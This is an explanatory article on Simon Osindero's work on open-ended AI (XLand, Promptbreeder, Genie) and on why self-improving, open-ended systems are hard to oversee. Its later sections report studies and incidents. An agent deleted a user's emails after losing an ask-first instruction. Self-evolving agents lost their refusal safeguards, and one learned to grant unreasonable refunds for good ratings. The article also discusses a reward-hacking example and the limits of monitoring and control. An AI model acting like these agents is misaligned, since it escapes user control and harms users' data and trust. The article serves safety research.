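# Simon Osindero on open-endedness and AI safety

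## What open-endedness means and where Osindero's views are recorded

Simon Osindero is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The usual example is biological evolution, which has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years, and biologists can use the earlier ones to understand the later ones. Some AI researchers want to build open-ended systems because they could keep making discoveries beyond their training data. Such systems would also be hard to predict, which raises safety concerns. Osindero has co-authored work on systems that improve themselves or generate worlds to train in and, more recently, proposals for governing large populations of AI agents.

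Osindero wrote a thesis at University College London in 2004 on statistical models of sensory coding in the brain. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Osindero and Yee Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which presented a method for training a many-layered neural network one layer at a time and helped revive interest in deep networks. Osindero's papers with DeepMind colleagues begin in 2016 and include *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The first describes a method in which many networks train side by side and the weaker ones copy from the stronger. The second is about how to split a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text.

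### What is on record

Osindero has not set out a view of open-endedness in any known essay, talk or interview. The closest source is *AI Rewind 2018*, a TWIML AI podcast episode of 3 January 2019 in which Osindero, then a staff research scientist at DeepMind, reviewed the past year's work in reinforcement learning (training agents by reward). The episode's description covers imitation learning, learning without external rewards, and meta-learning (learning how to learn). It lists fifteen papers, including two that Osindero co-wrote. Several of the fifteen are about how an agent explores, or finds new things to try, when rewards are rare. That problem is related to open-endedness, but the description does not mention open-endedness itself.

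Everything else is in papers with several authors. The dblp bibliography page *Simon Osindero*, which runs to July 2024, lists only one work by Osindero alone, the thesis. ML Anthology's page *Osindero, Simon* lists 35 publications, the latest from 2026, and all of them have co-authors.

Of these papers, *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) has the plainest link to the subject. It describes a model that generates playable game worlds and includes "Open-Endedness" among its keywords. Osindero and four others also wrote *Promptbreeder* (2023), about a program that evolves a language model's prompts together with the instructions for changing them. The reference list of *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) names Osindero as a co-author of two more papers, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which relate to the subject because they deal with populations of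 agents.

An older paper, *From Language Games to Drawing Games* (Fernando, Zenkova and colleagues, 2020), addresses open-endedness indirectly. Osindero is one of its four authors. The paper describes agents that learned to draw by playing games. In the simplest game, one agent draws a scene it sees, and a second agent judges from the drawing whether its own scene is the same. The better the second agent judges, the more reward the first one gets. The paper describes the artist's job as "to invent new and interesting games to play". Someone who did that indefinitely would be an open-ended system in the sense explained below. In the experiments, though, the researchers invented all the games and the agents only played them.

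Co-authored papers are limited evidence of what Osindero himself thinks. A name on a paper shows that the person contributed and was willing to stand behind the result, but not who had which idea or whether every author would defend every sentence. *Genie* has 25 authors and a statement of who did what, which credits Ashley Edwards, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel with the concept and Osindero with "technical advice". The paper is therefore decent evidence that Osindero took part in this line of work, but weak evidence of his personal views. The papers with four or five authors are somewhat better evidence of his views, but they have no such statement.

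Other people speak publicly for open-endedness at DeepMind. The announcement of a University of Cambridge seminar, *Open-Endedness and General Intelligence*, lists Rocktäschel as the laboratory's Open-Endedness Team Lead. Edward Hughes gave a talk in 2025 which Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025) summarises as a case for AI that defines problems as well as solving them. The most helpful definition for reading Osindero's papers comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which eight DeepMind researchers wrote without Osindero. Osindero has co-written at least one paper with each of the eight, and they cite three of Osindero's papers, so Osindero probably knows the definition well, but that does not make it Osindero's own.

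### From artificial life to a definition

The idea predates all of this work and comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe how researchers built simulated worlds such as Tierra and Avida, hoping that the creatures in them would grow ever more varied and intricate, as organisms have on Earth. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements, the activity statistics, to test whether this was happening in a given world. Alastair Channon's Geb passed the hardest version of the test, but it clearly fell far short of nature, and researchers began to argue about what they had been trying to measure. Carlo Maley had emphasized growing complexity in 1999, while Russell Standish emphasized novelty in 2003.

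Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman then applied the idea outside simulated ecosystems with an algorithm called novelty search. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that score best on a goal, such as the robots that walk furthest. Novelty search ignores the goal and keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. Starting from two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced significantly better walkers on average than direct selection for walking did. Stanley and colleagues attribute this to the way selecting for a goal discards stepping stones, such as a half-formed gait that earns no points but may lead to a good one. The abstract of a 2025 ICLR talk, *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, names Stanley, Lehman and Jeff Clune as the pioneers of open-endedness in AI.

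None of this defined "new" or "interesting". Hughes and colleagues define them in terms of prediction. A system produces a sequence of artefacts of any kind, such as aircraft designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer watches the sequence and learns to predict it. L(t, T) is the observer's expected error, or loss, on artefact number T after learning only from artefacts 1 to t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

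- Novelty: for every t and every T later than t, there is some T′ later than T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

In words, an observer who stops learning will always meet a later artefact that is harder to predict, while one who keeps learning finds any given future artefact easier to predict. Novelty does not require each artefact to be harder to predict than the last, or the loss to grow without limit. A loss that rises towards a ceiling without ever reaching it also satisfies the formula.

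As an invented example, suppose an observer who has seen 10 artefacts has an expected loss of 1.0 on artefact 20 and 1.6 on artefact 30. The later artefact is harder to predict, as novelty requires. After the observer has seen 15 artefacts, the expected loss on artefact 30 drops to 1.2, as learnability requires.

| Source of artefacts | Loss on no. 20 after seeing 10 | Loss on no. 30 after seeing 10 | Loss on no. 30 after seeing 15 |
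|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended system | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Random noise the observer has already modelled | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Noise whose kind changes arbitrarily | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Fixed dataset, sampled at random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The noise rows follow a television thought experiment that Hughes and colleagues take from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, one of the papers listed for Osindero's podcast. Someone watching static on a television can learn only how the static is distributed. After that, every new frame is equally unpredictable. If someone keeps switching the television to a different, arbitrary kind of static, the viewer does meet surprises, but the old channels don't help predict the next one, so learnability fails. The fixed dataset is learnable but fails novelty. Each sample helps the observer predict the rest until there is nothing left to learn (the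 loss falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to some floor), and the remaining samples don't get harder. Taken literally, the formula is stricter, because a model that stops learning at any point has the same expected loss on every future random sample. A randomly sampled fixed dataset therefore fails novelty from the start, not only once the observer has mastered it.

### Generality, continual learning and fixed goals

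Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, to distinguish open-endedness from generality. AlphaGo's artefacts are the successive strategies it reached in training. Experts found these surprising and could improve their own play by studying them, yet further training produced strategies that beat players who had done so. By the definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for those experts, though it could only play Go. Foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie chatbots, are general. But Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer able to model that dataset. It may look open-ended to a person because the dataset contains far more than anyone can remember.

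Continual learning is a learner's ability to keep learning without losing old skills, while open-endedness is a property of what a system produces, as judged by an observer. The two overlap. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), a survey in which Osindero had no part, describes open-ended learning algorithms as ones that keep setting new objectives, adapt to change and avoid forgetting. But a system can learn continually without being open-ended, as with a spam filter that updates itself every night but only ever labels messages as spam or not spam.

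Having no fixed goal is one way to achieve open-endedness, but Hughes and colleagues' definition does not require it. They count AlphaGo as open-ended even though its goal was always to win at Go. The program trained against itself, so its opponent kept changing. The literature often draws a sharper line between open-endedness and optimising a fixed goal. *Simulation Intelligence* contrasts open-ended search with methods that minimise a loss, and novelty search was built on the same contrast.

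### The claim about superhuman intelligence

Hughes and colleagues use the definition to argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. Making discoveries is among those tasks. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them has to be capable of it.
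3. Training on a fixed dataset does not produce open-endedness, for the reason given above.
4. A bigger dataset is unlikely to help. Good text and images may run short, and written culture seldom records how ideas came about, which is what a model would need to see in order to learn discovery from examples. Discovery also depends on reacting to what one has already found.
5. The fastest route is therefore to combine foundation models, which have absorbed a sense of what people find interesting, with algorithms that keep generating and testing new material.

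Steps 3 to 5 are partly a forecast. Hughes and colleagues expected gains from scaling up passive training to level off soon. They accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. A discovery by a model that had gone on to learn by trial and error would not contradict them, because they recommend that kind of training.

The argument is weaker where it moves from the first two steps to the definition. When the observer is human, the definition requires a sequence that humans can learn from, and a system could do what no human can without producing one. In the Go example, Hughes and colleagues point out that an average player stops being able to learn from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, once its play becomes strange enough. For that player it is no longer open-ended, though it is still superhuman. They answer that superhuman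 intelligence will interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it. That is a good reason to want such systems to be open-ended for humans, but it does not show that every superhuman system would be.

This is one case of a general objection, that whether something counts as open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. A student of aerospace engineering might find a series of aircraft designs both new and instructive, while a mouse could learn nothing from them and an alien expert would find nothing new. Stanley and colleagues had raised the same worry using the example of a bicycle, whose gears look like an innovation only to someone who has hills to climb. Hughes and colleagues call a DeepMind agent trained on billions of simulated tasks "finitely" open-ended, with a horizon of a month, because it stopped surprising people after about a month of training.

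Hughes and colleagues give two replies about the observer. The first is that once someone names the observer, researchers can test how well people predict the system and whether seeing more of it helps them. The second is that all reasonable observers may eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weighs every computable hypothesis. The first reply is sound as long as the observer fixes the measure of error before seeing the system, as Hughes and colleagues require. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artefacts and grade something else. The second reply is less useful because no real observer can carry out Solomonoff induction.

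The time horizon is harder to deal with, because novelty requires a harder-to-predict artefact to appear later but sets no date, so no finite run can prove or refute it. A long run without surprises might be a lull. An experimenter can measure only whether surprises continued until a given date for particular people. Hughes and colleagues allow that a system could act as its own observer, and a superhuman one with a better memory than ours might go on finding its own work open-ended after people could no longer follow it. They conclude that, for safety, the human observer has to come first.

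## Systems that generate their own tasks, worlds and improvements

DeepMind researchers built three systems that make good test cases for Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. XLand generates games for agents to learn from, Promptbreeder rewrites its own instructions, and Genie generates playable worlds. Osindero co-wrote the papers on Promptbreeder and Genie, but not the one on XLand. All three papers came out before the definition, so whether the systems meet it mostly has to be inferred. Newer work has since surpassed all three systems.

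### XLand

XLand is a simulated 3D environment where agents learn to play many different games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe each task as a combination of a world, a game and other players. A world is a landscape of floors and ramps with movable objects such as cubes and spheres. A game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. The player earns a point for every time step its goal is met, for up to 900 steps, or two minutes. The researchers estimate that a 9-by-9 grid allows more than 10^16 landscapes and that the relations allow more than 10^37 two-player games.

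Most of these tasks would teach a given agent nothing, because they are far too easy or far too hard for it. XLand therefore filters them, a process called dynamic task generation. For each candidate task, the system runs ten trial episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acts at random. The agent trains on the task only if three conditions hold:

- The agent rarely gets a high score. For example, the filter might reject any task on which the agent scored above 450 in one of its trials.
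- The agent reliably beats the random player, say by more than 2 points in all ten trials.
- The random player does badly, say with an average below 5 points.

As the agent improves, it outgrows some tasks and becomes ready for others. But thresholds that suit a beginner may hold back a more advanced agent, so XLand also adjusts the thresholds, using population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). Osindero is one of that paper's twelve authors.

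The method tunes hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as the learning rate. Many networks train side by side with different settings, and each periodically compares its performance with the rest. A network that is behind copies the weights and settings of a better one (the exploit step), then randomly changes the copied settings (the explore step) and continues training. The settings can therefore change during training, whereas an ordinary search looks for one fixed set.

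Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The aim is to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9, but a network can only follow the slope of 1.2 − (ax² + by²), where a and b are its settings. With a = 1 and b = 0, training brings x to zero but leaves y unchanged, so the true score stops at about 0.4. Swapping the settings gives the same score. But a network that copies the weights from the first run and then raises b can also reduce y and approach the maximum of 1.2.

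In XLand, each agent in a population had its own task thresholds, which evolved in this way. Stooke and colleagues trained five populations one after another. Agents in each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. For this step, the researchers cite, among other sources, a 2019 paper on distillation that Osindero co-wrote. The best earlier agents also joined the pool of opponents and raised the standard against which the system scored later agents. Osindero had a small direct part in XLand, as one of the people thanked in the acknowledgements for reviewing the manuscript.

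DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion training steps. The final agent was tested on tasks it had not trained on. It scored at least one point on 95% of them, and the rest were impossible for humans too. Its median score was 112% of a reference level set by earlier agents, and its 10th-percentile score was 82% of that level.

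Task filtering mattered most to these results. In a separate comparison, removing the filtering lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, while removing population-based training lowered it by about 20%. The agent coped with some situations it could not have met in training. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and climbed up. But it fell into inescapable pits, which the training worlds never contained, and it failed at tasks that required building several ramps.

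One can apply the definition by treating the versions of the agent saved during training as the artefacts. People saw new skills appear, and because difficulty rose gradually, the skills emerged in an order that observers could learn from. Stooke and colleagues call the process "potentially open-ended", limited only by the variety of the environment and the capacity of the network.

In 2023 DeepMind researchers published AdA, an agent trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues call AdA finitely open-ended, and say it levelled off because of the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. The original XLand probably had the same problem, because it could pick better games from those its designers had made possible but could not add a new kind of object or relation.

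### Promptbreeder

XLand adjusted the numbers in its task filter, while people set the filter's rules. Promptbreeder also changes some of the instructions it uses to make changes, so its improvement is self-referential. It does this entirely in text, without changing the weights of its underlying language model.

A task-prompt, P, is an instruction that goes before a question, such as a request to solve a maths problem and give the answer as a numeral. A mutation-prompt, M, is an instruction for changing a task-prompt, such as "Say that instruction again in another way". The program joins the two and gives them to the language model, which writes a new task-prompt:

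P′ = LLM(M + P)

It can change the mutation-prompt in the same way, using a further instruction, H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

One such H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The program has no step for rewriting H, so the self-reference stops at this level.

Each evolving bundle, called a unit of evolution in the paper, usually holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model applies the first task-prompt to a question, then applies the second to its own output to get the final answer. Some units also include worked solutions as examples. A unit's fitness is its accuracy on 100 random questions from the training set.

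Selection works by binary tournament. The program picks two units at random and overwrites the less fit one with a mutated copy of the other. Osindero and his four co-authors typically ran this with 50 units for 20 to 30 generations.

The program picks a mutation operator at random for each copy. The paper reports nine operators in five classes but describes ten procedures.

| Class | What happens |
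|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The model writes a task-prompt from the problem description alone, or rewrites an existing one using its mutation-prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | The model sees a list of current prompts, either in random order or ranked, or a history of past winners, and continues the list |
| Hypermutation | The model writes a new mutation-prompt, from scratch or from the old one, and the program applies it to the task-prompt at once |
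| Lamarckian mutation | The model sees a worked solution that led to a correct answer and guesses what the instruction was |
| Crossover and shuffling | The program borrows a task-prompt from another unit, or replaces some of the worked examples |

Several of these operators are meant to keep the prompts varied. An earlier method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, had stopped improving after about three rounds. Promptbreeder shows a run in which fitness kept rising to the end.

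Promptbreeder's best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, it scored 83.9%, against 80.2% for OPRO, a rival prompt optimiser that used the same model, PaLM 2-L. OPRO's best prompt was an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, while Promptbreeder's was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate-speech classification test, evolved prompts scored 89%, against 80% for a simple hand-written one. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, Promptbreeder scored 87.8%, below the 92.2% that a hand-designed method had scored on an older OpenAI model.

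The paper also reports an experiment that removed the self-referential parts one at a time, on the maths datasets and the hate-speech test. Nearly every removal made results worse. The only exception was drawing the initial mutation-prompts at random, which hurt results on GSM8K. The part that helped most was having the model re-describe the task when creating the first prompts, before any evolution. The experiment therefore supports the design as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the design works because the mutation-prompts improve over many generations.

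*Promptbreeder* makes the most direct statement on self-improvement of the three papers. It suggests that a network able to refine its own method of improvement, as well as its performance, could be a step on the way to open-ended self-improvement. Osindero co-wrote the paper with four others. Hughes and colleagues went further and listed Promptbreeder among existing open-ended systems.

That listing is open to question, because Promptbreeder measures fitness on a fixed benchmark. A system with a fixed goal can still be open-ended, but the maths problems, unlike AlphaGo's opponent, do not get harder as the system improves, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Once accuracy levels off, most prompts score too similarly for selection to favour one over another. The program would still produce differently worded prompts, but an observer could come to treat them as random variations, and novelty would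 fail as it does for a fixed dataset. Promptbreeder may well be open-ended for a while, but 20 to 30 generations are too few to show how long.

The Promptbreeder paper says the system "remains limited compared to the open-endedness of human thought processes". Promptbreeder can change the wording of its prompts, but not how many there are or the order in which it applies them. People can reorganise their way of thinking about a problem, and they think in images and tones of voice as well as in words. The paper suggests having prompts compete in a debate, which would supply the changing opponent that the benchmark lacks.

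### Genie

Genie avoids XLand's reliance on hand-built variety by learning to simulate games from video, so nobody has to program the objects and rules. Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of internet footage of 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level. The footage did not record which buttons the players pressed, so the model also had to learn what counts as an action.

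Genie has three parts:

1. The video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,024. This gives the rest of the system a shorter description to work with than raw pixels.
2. The latent action model looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and must sum up the change between them with one of eight codes. A decoder then tries to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and the code alone. To make this possible, the code has to carry the most important change, which is often the character's movement.
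3. The dynamics model takes the tokens of past frames and an action code, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. It is by far the largest part, with 10.1 billion of the 10.7 billion parameters.

To play, a person supplies a starting image, such as a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks one of the eight codes. Genie generates the next frame, the person picks again, and so on. The codes have no labels, but each has roughly the same effect across worlds, so players can learn them like the buttons on an unfamiliar controller.

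Bruce and colleagues also tested whether the codes could help to train an agent. They used CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. The latent action model labelled videos of expert play with its codes, and an agent learned to predict which code the expert would use in each situation. The researchers then matched codes to buttons using examples that included the real button presses. With only 200 of these examples, the agent solved as many levels as one that had learned from the expert's real actions throughout. This shows that the codes carry over to a new game, but because the agent learned from CoinRun videos, it does not show that agents can learn inside Genie's worlds.

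The paper says that Genie can generate "an endless variety" of worlds, but this is not the same as novelty in the defined sense. If someone keeps prompting the model with random images from a fixed collection, the worlds will all be different, but they won't meet the definition of novelty, just as random samples from a fixed dataset don't. If people keep thinking up new kinds of starting image, later worlds might continue to surprise an observer, but then the open-ended system would be the people and the model together.

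Genie remembered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at the rate it was trained on, so a place could change once it was out of view. It also ran at about one frame per second and sometimes produced unrealistic results.

### Where this work stood in 2025 and 2026

Genie's successors removed some of these limits. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, Genie 2 moved to photorealistic 3D worlds in 2024, with persistent memory and objects that behave consistently for longer. Genie 3 followed in 2025, and researchers then trained an agent inside the generated worlds, which the first Genie paper had described only as a hope.

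*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent of the same name that acts in virtual worlds. The agent attempted tasks in urban scenes generated by Genie 3, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A Gemini-based model scored the attempts, and the agent then trained on them. It improved on nearly all the tasks, often by 25 points or more. The paper calls this a preliminary example, and the gains are on tasks the agent practised, so they don't show how well its new skills transfer. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, New York University professor Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded.

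The experiment combines a learning agent with a source of worlds, the main elements of XLand and Genie. In 2019 Jeff Clune, who later co-authored Genie, suggested that open-ended learning could come from training an agent in a simulator able to produce any type of environment. Judging by XLand, such a system would still need a way to keep choosing worlds just beyond the agent's current ability.

Promptbreeder's approach has gone furthest in coding agents that rewrite their own software. Such an agent combines a language model with a program that controls what the model sees, which tools it uses and how it checks its work. Only the program changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of agent versions and the tasks each one passed or failed. To produce a new version, an agent edits its own code after studying one failure, comparing its results on two tasks,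 or comparing its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the family tree. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, this raised the score of a small open-weight Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same evolved program, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%, so the gains were not specific to Qwen.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. Their system, AIDE², made 99 attempts over eight days to rewrite such an agent, keeping only rewrites that raised its grade on data hidden from the agent. Seven rewrites passed, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a production agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike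 anything used for selection.

This is strong evidence that AI can improve research agents, but weaker evidence that the improved agents are better at making further improvements. During the eight-day run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the discovered agents, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it did the job better than the human-built agent. Both coding systems also select on fixed sets of tasks, as Promptbreeder did, so it is again unclear what happens when scores reach their ceiling.

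Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of its progress in late 2026. In October it reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide them or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). Kavukcuoglu was one of Osindero's co-authors on population-based training. Both accounts could be right. Srikanth and colleagues point out that research tends to need increasing effort for the same progress, so AI could be contributing a lot while the overall pace stays about the same.

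## Why open-ended systems are hard to oversee

Researchers other than Osindero have made the fullest arguments about overseeing open-ended systems, though several of them worked with Osindero on Promptbreeder or Genie. They worry that people can check only what a system has already produced or what they can foresee, and an open-ended system keeps producing new things that people can't foresee.

### Risk in the Promptbreeder and Genie papers

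The main text of *Promptbreeder* does not discuss risk. Osindero and his four co-authors end with the program's limits and look forward to "an exciting future" of more open-ended self-improvement.

The Promptbreeder paper notes that its system, unlike the earlier image-evolving system Picbreeder, works "without humans in the loop". In Picbreeder, a person looked at a batch of images and picked the ones that would have offspring, so an image spread only if somebody liked it. Promptbreeder selects by accuracy score, and a typical run creates 500 to 750 new units without anyone having to read one.

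When a program selects prompts by score, people can't reject a prompt for reasons the score doesn't measure. For instance, a prompt for detecting hate speech might raise accuracy by flagging every mention of a particular minority, and the program would copy it. People can still read the prompts afterwards, which is easier than interpreting changed network weights, but reading a prompt like "SOLUTION" doesn't explain why it works.

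In the impact statement of the Genie paper, which Osindero also co-wrote, Bruce and colleagues hope that people, including children, will use the technology to create their own games. They say they held back the trained model and its data so that they could first talk to researchers and the video game community. They do not discuss how to oversee agents that train in generated worlds.

Genie sometimes produces unrealistic results, which could matter for safety. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman expected many near-term risks to come from agents that learn in simulation and then fail in the real world.

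### The oversight argument

The argument that open-endedness itself makes oversight harder has three steps:

1. An open-ended system keeps producing artefacts that an observer with today's knowledge predicts badly.
2. A safety check made today relies on today's knowledge of what the system does and what could go wrong.
3. A system that passes the check today may therefore produce something unsafe later.

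Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal version. M_t is the observer's model after seeing artefacts 1 to t, and L_align(M_t, A) is the alignment loss that this model assigns to artefact A. A lower loss means a better fit with human values, and an artefact passes if its expected loss is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

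E[L_align(M_t, A_t′)] ≤ ε and E[L_align(M_t, A_t*)] > ε.

Suppose the loss threshold is 0.2. An observer who has seen 10 artefacts might expect a loss of 0.1 on artefact 20, which passes, and 0.5 on artefact 30, which fails. Approving the whole system based on artefact 20 would therefore be a mistake.

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that this failure does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, since neither refers to human values. A system could surprise people with chess openings forever without hurting anyone. Both losses in the formula also come from the same model, M_t, so the formula covers only cases where the observer at time t already rates the later artefact as misaligned. It leaves out the more dangerous case where that observer rates the artefact as fine and only a better-informed one could see the harm. To cover that case, the formula would have to compare M_t's rating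 with a later model's, or with the harm that actually occurs.

The first step concerns an observer who has stopped learning, but real overseers keep learning. Learnability means that each further artefact helps them predict later ones, but the help may be small, so they could keep improving and still be far behind. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, they forget old articles as they read new ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. Speed is another limit, and according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents already produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Some lessons also come too late, because people may learn to recognise a kind of failure only after it has happened.

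The second step is weaker than it looks, because some safety checks don't depend on predicting artefacts in detail. Few people could predict AlphaGo's next move, but everyone knew it could only place a stone on a board. Limits on what a system can access may hold however inventive it becomes, but they give less protection when the system can act widely in the world. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent called OpenClaw that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. This is good evidence that agents can escape control during long tasks, but not much evidence about novelty, since deleting emails is a familiar kind of harm.

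Ecoffet and colleagues add that open-ended processes may have large-scale regularities that people could predict and use. The evidence they cite from biology is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest devastated wildlife and did not control the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring predictability directly by running an open-ended search for a while, splitting it into copies that differ only in their later random choices, and seeing how far the copies diverge.

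It is also unclear how much safer a fixed goal is. Sheth and colleagues argue that a fixed reward at least helps people predict what a system will do, because high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. But there can be many ways to get a high reward. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again and again. Sheth and colleagues also adopt the definition by which AlphaGo counts as open-ended, even though its goal never changed. Their claim that open-ended systems lack a fixed objective is therefore true of only some systems that meet their definition.

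### Experiments on self-improving agents

Two recent studies, neither involving Osindero, tested whether agents stay safe as they change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined agents that update their model, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. In another, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's workflow to improve its coding scores. The researchers gave both agents a set of requests for harmful code before and after these changes, then again with an added instruction meant to restore caution.

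| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

A new workflow that looked harmless generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves also became less safe, even when those tasks were harmless.

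The decline was sometimes sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, an agent's behaviour was stable until about the 60th, then got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with good ratings. A check at the 50th interaction would have missed the problem.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must check whether a user has permission before acting. Language models edited the programs over several generations to make them run more efficiently, and every selected program had to pass a full set of tests. After the fourth generation, the researchers introduced a new rule about where permission comes from. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, while the original, slower programs still worked. One optimisation,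 safe under the old rules, was to save the result of a permission check instead of repeating it.

Zhang and colleagues then used existing software for evolving agents, which keeps an archive of programs and ranks them by score. In 22 of 48 runs, old scores kept an unsafe program in first place even though the archive contained a correct one. Retesting the archive under the new rules fixed this on the original tests, but 3 of the 48 programs still proved unsafe in tests with new combinations of events.

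In both studies, passing an early test stopped being a good guide to later behaviour, as the third step of the argument predicts. But the cause was more ordinary than the first step suggests, because the failures were of familiar kinds that existing or updated tests could detect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the rules were new. Repeating the tests therefore helps a great deal if somebody knows what to test for. An open-ended system might eventually fail in ways that nobody has a test for, and neither experiment ran long enough to show whether that happens.

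Other results are more reassuring. *SAHOO* (2026) reports up to 20 rounds of self-improvement on each of 189 coding, maths and truthfulness tasks. With safeguards that monitored drift from its original goals, the system never fell below the researchers' threshold for keeping to its constraints. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model improved its own safety training using a written description of how it should behave. It invented difficult cases and graded its own answers, so a misunderstanding of the description could affect both. These are short runs on well-understood tasks, and success there may not carry over to larger systems. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which describes a coding agent that rewrites itself, expresses confidence that the work "was never unsafe" but says that scaled-up versions could be.

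### Control and creativity

Even if people could detect every failure, they would still need a way to steer the system. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this as a tension between control and creativity, and illustrate it with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other. The first society will probably discover more, including better weapons. The second is safer in that respect but may never develop the technology.

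The designer of an open-ended system influences its products only indirectly, much as a regulator influences an economy. Ecoffet and colleagues separate what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents come to pursue. The rewards can diverge from what the designer wants, and the agents' goals can diverge from the rewards. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but people pursue things that used to promote them, such as food and sex, and now use birth control to have sex without reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such divergence is always bad, because much of what people value, such as art and justice, also goes beyond reproduction. But a designer can't count on the divergence being good.

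People could help by choosing which artefacts to develop further or by stopping a dangerous agent. But human attention is scarce, so the authors suggest training models of human preferences to make some of these choices. They also propose a benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. They offer these as research directions and give few confident recommendations.

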